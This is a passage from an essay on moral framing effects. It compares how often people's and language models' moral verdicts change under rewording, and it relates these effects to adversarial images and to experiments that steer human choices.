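|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Sure option | 22% | 0% |
| Sure option | Gamble | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble | Sure option | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble | Gamble | 28% | 6% |
| Total who switch | | 50% | 94% |

Both populations would produce exactly the results Tversky and Kahneman reported. If people's answers to the two versions were unrelated, about 62% would switch.

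A small difference between groups is weak evidence that individual verdicts are stable. If a share p gives a verdict under one framing and a share q gives it under the other, the proportion of people who would switch lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, 76% of one group and 80% of the other said that Karl should not push the man. So between 4% and 44% of people could change their verdict with the order, though the higher figures require changes in one direction to nearly cancel out changes in the other.

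To narrow the range, researchers have to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, because they thought comparisons between groups could not show how far such effects extend. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, which is a narrower claim than saying moral judgments are generally unreliable.

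In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, the same people read both versions of the disease problem in turn, and 71% chose the sure option in the version about lives saved, compared with 55% in the version about deaths. By the formula above, between 16% and 74% of them must have switched. About 20% showed the framing effect, which is close to the minimum. But these figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, and people who see both versions may try to be consistent.

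Asking people both versions of a question can also exaggerate the framing effect, because people sometimes change their answer when the same version is repeated. A good study would therefore give some participants the same version twice and subtract their rate of switching from the rate among participants who saw both versions.

### The dispute over reliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, the moral beliefs people hold without inferring them from anything else. As Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, a moral intuition needs independent support if people formed it in circumstances that make such intuitions unreliable, and if they ought to know this. He also holds that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and that people ought to know that they do. He concludes that in those circumstances,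 moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton replies that framing effects undermine the justification of moral intuitions only if they are large enough to make error likely, because almost no source of belief, including sight, is perfectly reliable. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if its holder should think the chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton estimated the effect of framing in published experiments by subtracting one group's result from the other's. In Haidt and Baron's used-car experiment, for example, the order of presentation made a difference of 22 percentage points, so Demaree-Cotton inferred that 78% of people would have given the same answer either way. Across 30 statistically significant results, this figure ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged 80%, which Demaree-Cotton tentatively thought high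 enough for moral intuitions to be initially justified.

McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues object that a difference between groups is not the probability that a person's judgment depends on the framing. As the calculation for the disease problem shows, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the smallest possible number of people who switch, so at most 80% could be unaffected. In the used-car case, the unaffected share could be anywhere from 54% to 78%. Demaree-Cotton's figure is correct only if nobody moves in the opposite direction to the group as a whole.

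Sometimes that assumption is roughly true, as the 20% found by McKenzie and colleagues suggests. But one of the experiments that Demaree-Cotton lists shows how badly it could fail. Participants judged whether someone is obliged to shoot one person to save others. When the person with the gun was "Jim" instead of "you", the share of non-philosophers who said yes rose from 19% to 53%, but the share of philosophers fell from 36% to 9%. Combining equal numbers of each group would give 27.5% and 31%, which looks like almost no effect. I use these results only as an illustration, because Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested this kind of change in a larger study and concluded that it probably has no effect on either group. Demaree-Cotton also doubts that it is a framing effect, because people know relevant things about themselves that they do not know about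 Jim.

Other features of the estimate make it too pessimistic. It averages only the significant results, leaving out cases in which the framing made no detectable difference. Also, if 20% of people switch their judgment between two descriptions, each of them is right under one description, so framing alone makes 10% of judgments wrong on average, not 20%. The remaining 80% of people may be wrong for other reasons.

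Ordinary moral judgments may also be subject to several irrelevant influences at once. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that none did would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry but knows of no research on how such influences combine. The experiments don't show whether everyone is occasionally susceptible or a minority is susceptible most of the time.

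Andow argues that even if most verdicts are stable, framing is still a problem because it changes how strongly people hold them. For example, two people may both feel that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them and that the state should support disabled people. If one feels the first more strongly and the other the second, they will probably design very different benefit systems. Andow cites an experiment by Liao and colleagues on a trolley case in which the side track loops back towards the five people. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that diverting the trolley is permissible averaged 3.8 after the standard case and 3.1 after one that involved pushing someone.

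That average crosses the midpoint of 3.5, so some people may have changed sides while others became less sure. But the general point is sound, so a yes-or-no question can miss part of a framing effect. Andow suggests that philosophers could consider only the direction of their intuitions and ignore their strength, but doubts that they can always tell when strength is influencing them.

None of these calculations gives a threshold below which people should stop trusting their moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues argue that the threshold depends on what is at stake, so an error rate that is harmless in a questionnaire might be unacceptable in a decision that could break up a family.

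### Whether expertise and time help

If practice protects anyone from framing effects, it should protect philosophers who specialise in ethics, because they have spent years with cases like these. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave them tests that included a pair of cases, one in which someone snatches a drowning person's life preserver and one in which someone who has a life preserver fails to offer it to a drowning person. The table shows the share of each group who rated the two as morally equal, using figures collected by Demaree-Cotton.

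| Group | In one order | In the other order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
| Academics outside philosophy | 42% | 23% | 19 points |
| Philosophers | 38% | 25% | 13 points |
| Ethicists with a PhD | 38% | 17% | 21 points |

The order of the cases also seemed to affect some of the principles the philosophers endorsed. At the end, they said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Of those who had first read cases in which the death was a side effect, 62% said killing as a means was worse, compared with 46% of those who had first read cases in which it was a means. Other academics showed no reliable difference on this question (51% and 55%). Perhaps philosophers are more inclined to adopt a principle that fits the verdicts they have just given, in which case their training could spread an error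 from their verdicts to their principles. But the order made no reliable difference to the philosophers' views on a principle about acts and omissions, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the evidence tentative.

Their 2015 study gave philosophers a better chance to avoid these effects. It included 497 philosophers, 104 of them professors specialising in ethics. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and then had to wait 15 seconds before seeing the question. Philosophers were as susceptible as non-philosophers to both wording and order. The effects were no smaller among participants who had to wait, who already knew the trolley problem or the research on framing, who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issues tested.

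The experiment does not show that reflection never helps. Fifteen seconds is a short time to think about a moral dilemma, and people in the other half of the study could also take as long as they liked, so the experiment compared an enforced pause with an optional one. The result for expertise is harder to explain away, especially since philosophers do better than other people on some tests of reasoning, such as simple mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer.

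Horvath and Wiegmann tested a wider range of framing effects. They gave expert ethicists and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. One was based on the disease problem. In another, Carl can save five swimmers by making a noise that draws a shark towards a fisherman. Participants rated whether Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other.

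Across the five scenarios combined, framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but chance could explain the difference. Under a strict test (p < 0.05, two-sided), framing significantly affected the ethicists only in the scenario based on the disease problem. The wording of the shark case also significantly affected laypeople. Under a more lenient, one-sided test, framing affected laypeople in four scenarios and ethicists in three. With five such tests, however, there is about a 23% chance of at least one false positive even if framing has no effect.

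Horvath and Wiegmann think the ethicists had a real advantage in the shark case, but they concede in the discussion below their article that it may not remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They also point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments which framings experts would resist. So expertise may protect people from particular framing effects, but researchers would have to find those effects one by one.

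Showing people the two cases together seems to help more than giving them extra time or training. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people each judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. That figure makes the inconsistency look larger than it was, because even a one-step difference counted, and the average gap across all pairs was only about one step.

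The researchers then asked everyone to judge the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens as before, another saw each pair on one screen, and a third saw each pair together with their own earlier answers and a question about whether those answers were consistent. People fully resolved 38% of their inconsistencies when they saw the cases separately and 52% when they saw them together. Adding the earlier answers and the question did not raise this share (51%). It may have reduced the size of the remaining gaps, but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

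Random variation would make some inconsistent pairs look more consistent the second time, but it cannot explain why total inconsistency across all pairs also fell, from 5.1 to 3.7 points out of 25 in the first group and from 5.1 to 3.0 in the second. People seem to want to treat like cases alike, at least when they can see that the cases are alike. But at least a third of all pairs remained inconsistent after the second round, and some people kept an inconsistency even after acknowledging it. An outside critic might help, since Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, found in two samples representative of the UK population that people are better at noticing inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than in their own.

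Extra time reduces visual errors more than it reduces framing effects. People often misname an animal shown for a fraction of a second, but with no time limit they usually name it correctly, even in an adversarial image. A longer look provides more information about the animal, but another 15 seconds with the sentence "400 people will die" provides no new facts, which may be why a pause helped the philosophers so little. The nearest moral equivalent of a longer look is probably a second description of the same case. But someone who makes their verdicts on the two descriptions agree may still settle on the wrong one, and they have no equivalent of the unaltered photograph that a viewer can check a guess against.

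Some visual effects also persist even with unlimited viewing time, as the small bias in the paired-image experiments did. McKenzie and colleagues describe a drawing of two tables whose tops have identical dimensions on the page, although one looks longer and narrower. The illusion arises because the visual system interprets the drawing as a scene with depth, which works well for real tables. One patient, who lost their sight at the age of three and regained it 40 years later, does not see the illusion because they have difficulty seeing depth. People who do see it continue to see it even after measuring the tabletops and learning that they are identical.

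## People and language models tested on the same moral rewordings

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, so researchers can give it a moral case in exactly the words that people read. This makes comparison with people easier than in vision. In several experiments, models' moral verdicts changed with rewording, but the same rewordings were not tested on people, so the results cannot show that models' verdicts are less stable than people's. Experiments that tested both models and people had mixed results. In some, models shifted more than people. In others, both shifted but in different ways, or people shifted while models hardly did.

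### What a matched test requires

People and models should judge the same versions of the same cases, with the same answer options. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Sonnet, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, on dilemmas from earlier studies of people, keeping the original wording, options and rating scales. When a model declined to answer on the grounds that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose anyway.

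Researchers also have to balance the order of the options, since a model may favour a label or position regardless of what the option describes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this problem in an earlier study that used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and one group or another must die. In that study's data, choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group about three times out of four, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have appeared to prefer saving more lives. Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" and gave them to Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. Nearly every valid answer was "(B)", yet the standard analysis still showed strong preferences, mostly the opposite of those the model had shown before.

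A model's answer can also vary between runs on the same text, because models usually pick each word partly at random. Suppose a model calls an act wrong 90% of the time. Two runs on identical text will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the time. If a rewording lowers the rate to 80%, runs on the old and new text will disagree 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%, of the time. Most of that disagreement would occur without the rewording. To isolate the rewording's effect, researchers have to run each version many times, or at least measure how often the model's answers differ on identical text.

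Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took the second approach. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all released between September 2024 and April 2025, each judged every post three times. On average, a model's three verdicts differed in about 8% of posts. Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute largely to this random variation.

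That comparison slightly favors the models, because three verdicts are more likely to disagree than two. If a model varies between two verdicts on a post, chance should change its usual verdict only a third to two thirds as often as it makes three verdicts disagree, or in about 3 to 6% of posts. The trivial edits therefore probably had a small effect beyond chance.

The fairest way to test people is to give each version to a different group, since someone who reads both may try to be consistent. A model can be given both because it can start afresh each time. But the difference between two groups of people isn't comparable to the rate at which a model changes its verdicts. As the disease problem showed, the difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people who would switch, while the model's rate counts every switch, including random ones.

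Ideally, the cases should also be new to the model. *A moral Turing test* reports that two 2022 versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern as 30 people on a well-known set of dilemmas. They endorsed sacrificing one person more readily when the harm was impersonal (diverting a trolley) than when it was personal (pushing a man off a footbridge). These dilemmas and people's answers to them are all over the internet, so the models may simply have picked up the pattern from their training text.

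### "Should I?" and "Should I not?"

The best evidence that models shift where people do not comes from *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The study compared language models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, models showed a stronger preference for doing nothing, known as omission bias, than people did. This result does not show that models are brittle, because it may matter morally whether a harm comes from acting or from failing to act.

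The second experiment, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". In an invented example, someone asks "Should I report my colleague?" and later asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" An adviser who answers "no" both times has recommended silence and then reporting. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in this way, so their advice flipped with the wording, while people showed no such bias.

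An earlier version of the paper tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o was the one exception to the bias towards "no". A third experiment, with 491 people, found both biases again when models judged everyday dilemmas. People showed neither bias on those dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

This is a good test because the rewording leaves the available actions unchanged and people judged the same dilemmas. But it covers only one rewording, which people happen to resist. The comparison could come out quite differently with wording that does sway people, such as "200 will be saved" versus "400 will die".

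### New labels for the same choice

Oh and Demberg then rebuilt the Moral Machine data with balanced options and tested four open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The number before the "B" is the model's number of adjustable weights, in billions. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed between 20% and 53% of the answers, depending on the model. Even the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt for only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

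Some of this instability would have appeared even without a change of labels, because the researchers compared single answers and left some randomness in the models' output. Indifference may explain some of the rest. In dilemmas where the victims differed only in sex, Llama 3.1 70B failed to give the same answer to three prompts about 70% of the time, close to the 75% expected from coin tosses. When the choice was between people and pets, it failed 16% of the time. Someone who sees no reason to save a man rather than a woman might also answer at random, without making a moral mistake.

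The researchers did not give the relabelled dilemmas to people. They cite evidence that models change their survey answers in response to typos and similar changes that people ignore. It is reasonable to guess that people would ignore the new labels too.

### Adding an emotion

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to short descriptions of behaviour. For example, they took a description of buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and began one version with "Feeling joy" and another with "Feeling remorse". Seven models, released between 2024 and late 2025, rated how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7.

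The study included claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion sometimes reversed which pair the model rated higher on average. The highest rate of reversal was 20% of groups, for Llama 3.1 8B. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models in the study, were 3% and 4%.

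Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts that models do, but their evidence about people is thin. It comes from four annotators who rated 100 situations about everyday conflicts. These situations came from a different collection, so the 20% figure has no human baseline. The annotators' average rating rose by 0.20 points with a positive emotion and by 0.25 with a negative one. Qwen3 8B moved much further, by +1.21 and −1.15, but GPT-5.1 moved by only +0.12 and −0.24, similar in size to the human shifts. The annotators also differed a great deal from one another. With a negative emotion, one annotator's average rating fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85.

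The instructions may also have exaggerated the models' response. The prompt showed a model all three versions and asked it to consider how much the added emotions changed the acceptability of the behaviour, which is close to asking for a different rating. Emotions may also be relevant to the judgement. Remorse suggests that someone recognises a wrong, and all four annotators, like most of the models, rated behaviour as more acceptable when the person felt it. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that small models overreact to emotional words, but not that current models react more than people do.

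### Retelling the story

Two larger studies found bigger effects but did not compare the models with people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite the Reddit posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. Retelling a post in the third person changed 27% of verdicts, far more than random variation can explain. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's vocabulary changed 21%.

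The second rewrite also changed the question from whether the narrator is "the asshole", the forum's wording, to whether the narrator is "at fault". A person can be obnoxious without being at fault, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a careful change of perspective can alter how much control or intention the narrator seems to have.

Verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts on the original posts, and so did moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which developers use to set a model's general behaviour. In a wider sample that included rewritten posts, the models blamed the narrator alone 38% of the time when they had to choose a verdict, but only 9% of the time when they received the story without being asked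 to judge it. Many of the replies to the story alone offered support and practical advice. The exact drop is uncertain because another model sorted these replies into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed only 66% of the time. People may also be gentler when a friend tells them a story than when they are asked for a verdict, but the experiment didn't include people, so it can't establish whether the models' change of tone is unusual.

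In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, on moral, medical and legal dilemmas and on conflicts between obligations to other people. They used ordinary paraphrases as a baseline. Reframing the dilemmas changed 28.6% of decisions on average. Averaging their results for plain paraphrases gives about 18%, so much of the instability had little to do with framing. Making the description more vivid had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

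Retelling a scenario in terms of a particular value had the strongest effect, changing 33 to 43% of decisions in the moral dilemmas, compared with 12 to 14% for paraphrases. The researchers chose a value that favoured the option the model had originally rejected, so the retelling was closer to attempted persuasion than to neutral rewording. Their own example also arguably changes the facts, since it turns an online post with "harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". People might well change their minds about removing the post after reading the new version, and they would have some reason to.

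### When both people and models respond

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) come closest to a matched test in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They used 302 dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule to achieve some good. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. One variation adds that killing the leader could prevent further deaths and crimes. Another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

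The 22 models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Each gave 60 answers to every version, covering three question formats and both orders of the options. The rewordings made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In the human test, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of each dilemma. People shifted in the same direction, by 8 points when the text stressed consequences, 11 when it stressed suffering and 12 when it involved someone close to them.

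Most models responded most strongly to consequences, which had the smallest effect on people. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models give more weight to reasons spelled out in the text and people more to feeling. This may be right, but the ranking of the three effects in people is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for consequences (4 to 13 points) and relationships (5 to 19 points) overlap. Participants were also told to follow their first intuition, which may have favoured feeling over calculation. The models' averages come from all the dilemmas that had each variation, while those for people come from only 20 dilemmas.

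The researchers then checked whether the dilemmas in which rewording changed people's answers most were also the ones in which it changed the models' answers most. GPT-5.1 showed almost no relationship, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.11 for the three variations. The correlations for GPT-4o mini were higher, at 0.28 to 0.50. Across all models and variations, 48 of the 66 correlations were positive, but only six exceeded 0.45, roughly the level needed for statistical significance with 20 dilemmas.

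The human data are too noisy for the low correlations to mean much. Only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so chance would move the measured shift for a single dilemma by about 11 or 12 points in either direction. The shifts that Sauter and Schirmer report for people vary between dilemmas by about 11 points for consequences and about 15 or 16 for the other two variations, which is not much more than chance would produce. Even a model that matched people perfectly would have a low correlation with these data. A survey of several hundred people per version would show whether the models' shifts match people's.

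These changes involve considerations that may matter, so they are not perturbations. Preventing further killings is a reason to act, and many people believe they owe more to their family than to strangers. The study therefore tests whether people and models give such considerations similar weight, rather than whether irrelevant wording sways them.

### When people shift and models do not

For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 descriptions of behaviour from earlier research and reworded each slightly to change its meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1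 further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and the others from 2024 and 2025.

| Original | New version | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
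| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour gets in | Before an elderly mosquito gets in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection | Into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur's extra training on human responses therefore made almost no difference here.

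The correlation between people's ratings and each model's was at least 0.97 on the original descriptions but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded versions. Testing only the originals would have suggested that the models judged almost exactly as people do. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how similar two texts look rather than to what they mean.

That conclusion fits the prisoner and beard examples better than the trap example. GPT-4o mini still rated killing rats as unethical, but its rating moved 2.4 points towards acceptance, so it was not treating the two texts alike. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. People still gave a positive average rating to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which suggests that some of them missed the change. A model could also have treated an odd word as a typo, although the instructions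 warned both people and models that strange wording was intentional.

Sauter and Schirmer's study also found cases where rewording a dilemma affected people's answers but not those of most models. In dilemmas that included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, all three variations shifted people's answers considerably and the models' hardly at all. This may be because models are trained to follow instructions. Most models also did not change their answers when the researchers emphasised a patient's agony in cases about assisted dying.

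Too little sensitivity is evidence against a shared concept, just as too much is, because a system isn't treating a feature as relevant if changing it doesn't affect the verdict. Someone who approved equally of campaigns to free the innocent and the guilty would seem not to have understood what was good about freeing the innocent. The robust network failed in the same way when it kept giving an altered digit its old label after people had begun to see a different digit.

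A test that uses only irrelevant changes can therefore be misleading, because a program that answered "wrong" to everything would pass it. Using only relevant changes doesn't solve the problem, since a program that answered at random would change its verdict half the time. Researchers need to make both kinds of change to the same cases and see whether the system responds much more to the relevant ones. None of the experiments above does this with both people and models, although the materials exist. Researchers could take the prisoner item, add a paraphrase and a version with a sentence about the weather, and give all the versions to both groups.

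### Whether more capable models shift less

Larger and newer models have generally been more stable under irrelevant or nearly irrelevant changes. The table combines results from two studies that measured different things, so the percentages can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Year | Answers changed by "(A)" and "(B)" labels (Oh and Demberg) | Groups of claims reversed by a negative emotion (Saim and Jiang) |
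|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 53% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 38% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 36% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | – | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 20% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | – | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | – | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2025 | – | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2025 | – | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | – | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | – | 3% |

Qwen3 30B was more stable than Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than twice as many weights, so size doesn't fully explain stability. A model can also be stable under one change and not under another. Of the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared, GPT-4.1 changed the fewest verdicts when they retold the story (17%) but the most when they moved the instructions to the system message (39%, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

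Letting models reason at length before they answer has not helped much. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models built to reason this way, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19% of their verdicts still changed. When Sauter and Schirmer switched on reasoning in GPT-5.1, its average shifts changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Making philosophers pause for 15 seconds also did little to help.

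When a change may be relevant, it is hard to say whether a model improves by responding to it more or less. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to context than older ones, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek responded more. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's steadiness shows good judgment or a failure to notice emotional cues that matter. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that human biases work well in many circumstances, though not all, so removing them could make a model's decisions worse.

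The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, about a year behind the current ones. If the trend in the table has continued, labels and stray emotional words should affect current models less. The experiments give much less reason to expect improvement on changes of meaning, because Schröder and colleagues tested nothing more recent than Centaur and found the smallest response to such changes in GPT-4o mini, which was not the oldest model in their study.

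## Human judgment under deliberately optimised influence

Adversarial images are made by searching for a change that causes an error, while moral dilemmas are usually worded without such a search. Citing framing effects alongside adversarial images to show that humans make errors too therefore overlooks a difference in the pressure that people and machines are under.

### Framing effects and adversarial images compared

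At each step of an attack on a network, the attacker learns how a small change to any of the about 150,000 values in a typical picture would affect the label. A psychologist who replaces "will be saved" with "will die" needs a few hundred answers to learn the effect of that single change. Framing researchers do some searching, since they reuse the problems that produce large effects, but they have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible wordings.

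Strong random noise also misleads networks far less often than much fainter adversarial changes, which are found by searching for inputs that cause errors. A framing experiment involves no such search, so its natural machine counterpart is a network given random noise or a language model given a paraphrase.

It is less clear that moral framing and adversarial images differ in whether people notice the change. A person reading the disease problem sees every word but has no way of knowing that other wording would have led to a different answer, and a person looking at a faintly altered photograph cannot see the alteration. Seeing both versions side by side lets the reader compare the wording and perhaps correct the inconsistency, but a faint perturbation is still hard to see in such a comparison. However, perturbations made with robust networks are often large enough to see, and they have the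 strongest effects on people.

Everyone agrees that an adversarially altered image of a panda still shows a panda, but there is no agreed answer about whether to divert a trolley. A framing experiment can therefore show that some moral verdicts are wrong without showing which ones. The contrast is weaker for images produced by robust networks, because researchers disagree about what those images show.

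A change in wording or an image perturbation may also carry relevant information. A doctor's choice between "survive" and "die" can hint at how good a treatment is, and a perturbation can contain patterns that predict the label. An experimenter can remove most of the hint by telling participants that a computer chose the wording at random, but there is no equally simple remedy when a perturbation adds part of a cat to the image.

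The most important difference between framing studies and tests with adversarial images is that adversarial images come from a search for inputs that cause errors. Framing studies measure how often judgments change when the presentation varies in ways that could easily occur in daily life. Tests with adversarial images measure something nearer the worst case, which is the most an attacker can achieve within set limits, though a better attack might find more failures.

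People's low susceptibility to ordinary influence is weak evidence about their susceptibility in the worst case. Suppose one wording in 10,000 would reverse someone's verdict. A researcher who tries 100 wordings at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, but a program that could try a million would find about a hundred on average. Comparing people with networks under attack would require running such a search against people.

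### Training a program to steer people

People tire and remember, so nobody can put a million versions of a question to the same person. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) avoided this problem by training one neural network to imitate people's choices and a second, the adversary, to steer the imitation. They then tested the adversary on real people. Researchers who show people images made to fool networks use a similar method, but their networks were trained to classify photographs, not to imitate the participants.

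In the first task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It aimed to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. The adversary tended to place the target's rewards where the person was likely to collect them, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it.

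A shift of 20 percentage points is ten times what the faintest adversarial images produced. But these people had a good reason for their preference, because the target did give a reward more often when they tried it. Reasoning sensibly from rigged evidence is a different failing from treating an irrelevant feature as relevant.

Another task is a closer parallel to an adversarial image. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, which did not affect the right response to each one, and it received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw a random sequence. Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, so part of this gap may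 come from differences between the people in them.

In a third task, each person could invest up to 20 units in each of ten rounds. The investment tripled, and the adversary set how much to give back. When trained to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to gain trust, then cut its repayments, and gave back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than one that repaid at random. A version trained to equalise the two players' earnings also worked, so the method can serve benign aims too.

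How well an attack worked depended heavily on whom or what it was built to influence. Against a model that imitated human players, the adversary trained for people got the target chosen 76.4% of the time in the first task, compared with 58.1% for one trained against a simple learning algorithm. If visual attacks behave similarly, perturbations from ordinary networks have small effects on people because they are poorly suited to people, who may still have serious weaknesses. The much larger effects of perturbations from robust networks support this explanation.

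### Timing a moral decision

None of these tasks involved a moral question. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tried to steer moral verdicts without changing the case. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then looked at two possible answers while a camera tracked their eyes. Without telling them, the computer chose one answer at random as the target. It prompted participants to decide as soon as they had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and the other answer for at least 250.

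Twenty participants chose the target 58.2% of the time, and 21 others did so 55.4% of the time in a second experiment. In interviews afterwards, the first group showed no awareness that their gaze had affected when they were prompted to answer. The idea is that people consider whichever answer they are looking at, so a well-timed prompt makes them choose while they are leaning towards it, when they might have changed their minds a moment later.

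Newell and Le Pelley (2018) repeated the experiment and found no effect on moral judgments. They also identified a flaw in the original study's main analysis, which excluded trials that timed out because the participant had not looked at both answers for long enough within three seconds. Someone who firmly believes that murder is never justifiable might hardly glance at the other answer. If "never" is the target, the person chooses it and the trial counts, but if "sometimes" is the target, the trial times out and is excluded. Participants would then choose the target in more than half of the remaining trials even if the timing had no influence.

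Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that participants in Newell and Le Pelley's failed replication had firmer opinions on the questions than those in the original study. They therefore chose 36 moral questions on which similar students were roughly evenly divided, and tested 56 people. Participants chose the target in 62.7% of the moral trials that didn't time out. However, 24% of the moral trials did time out, and in those participants chose the target only 20% of the time. Across all the moral trials, they chose it 52.3% of the time.

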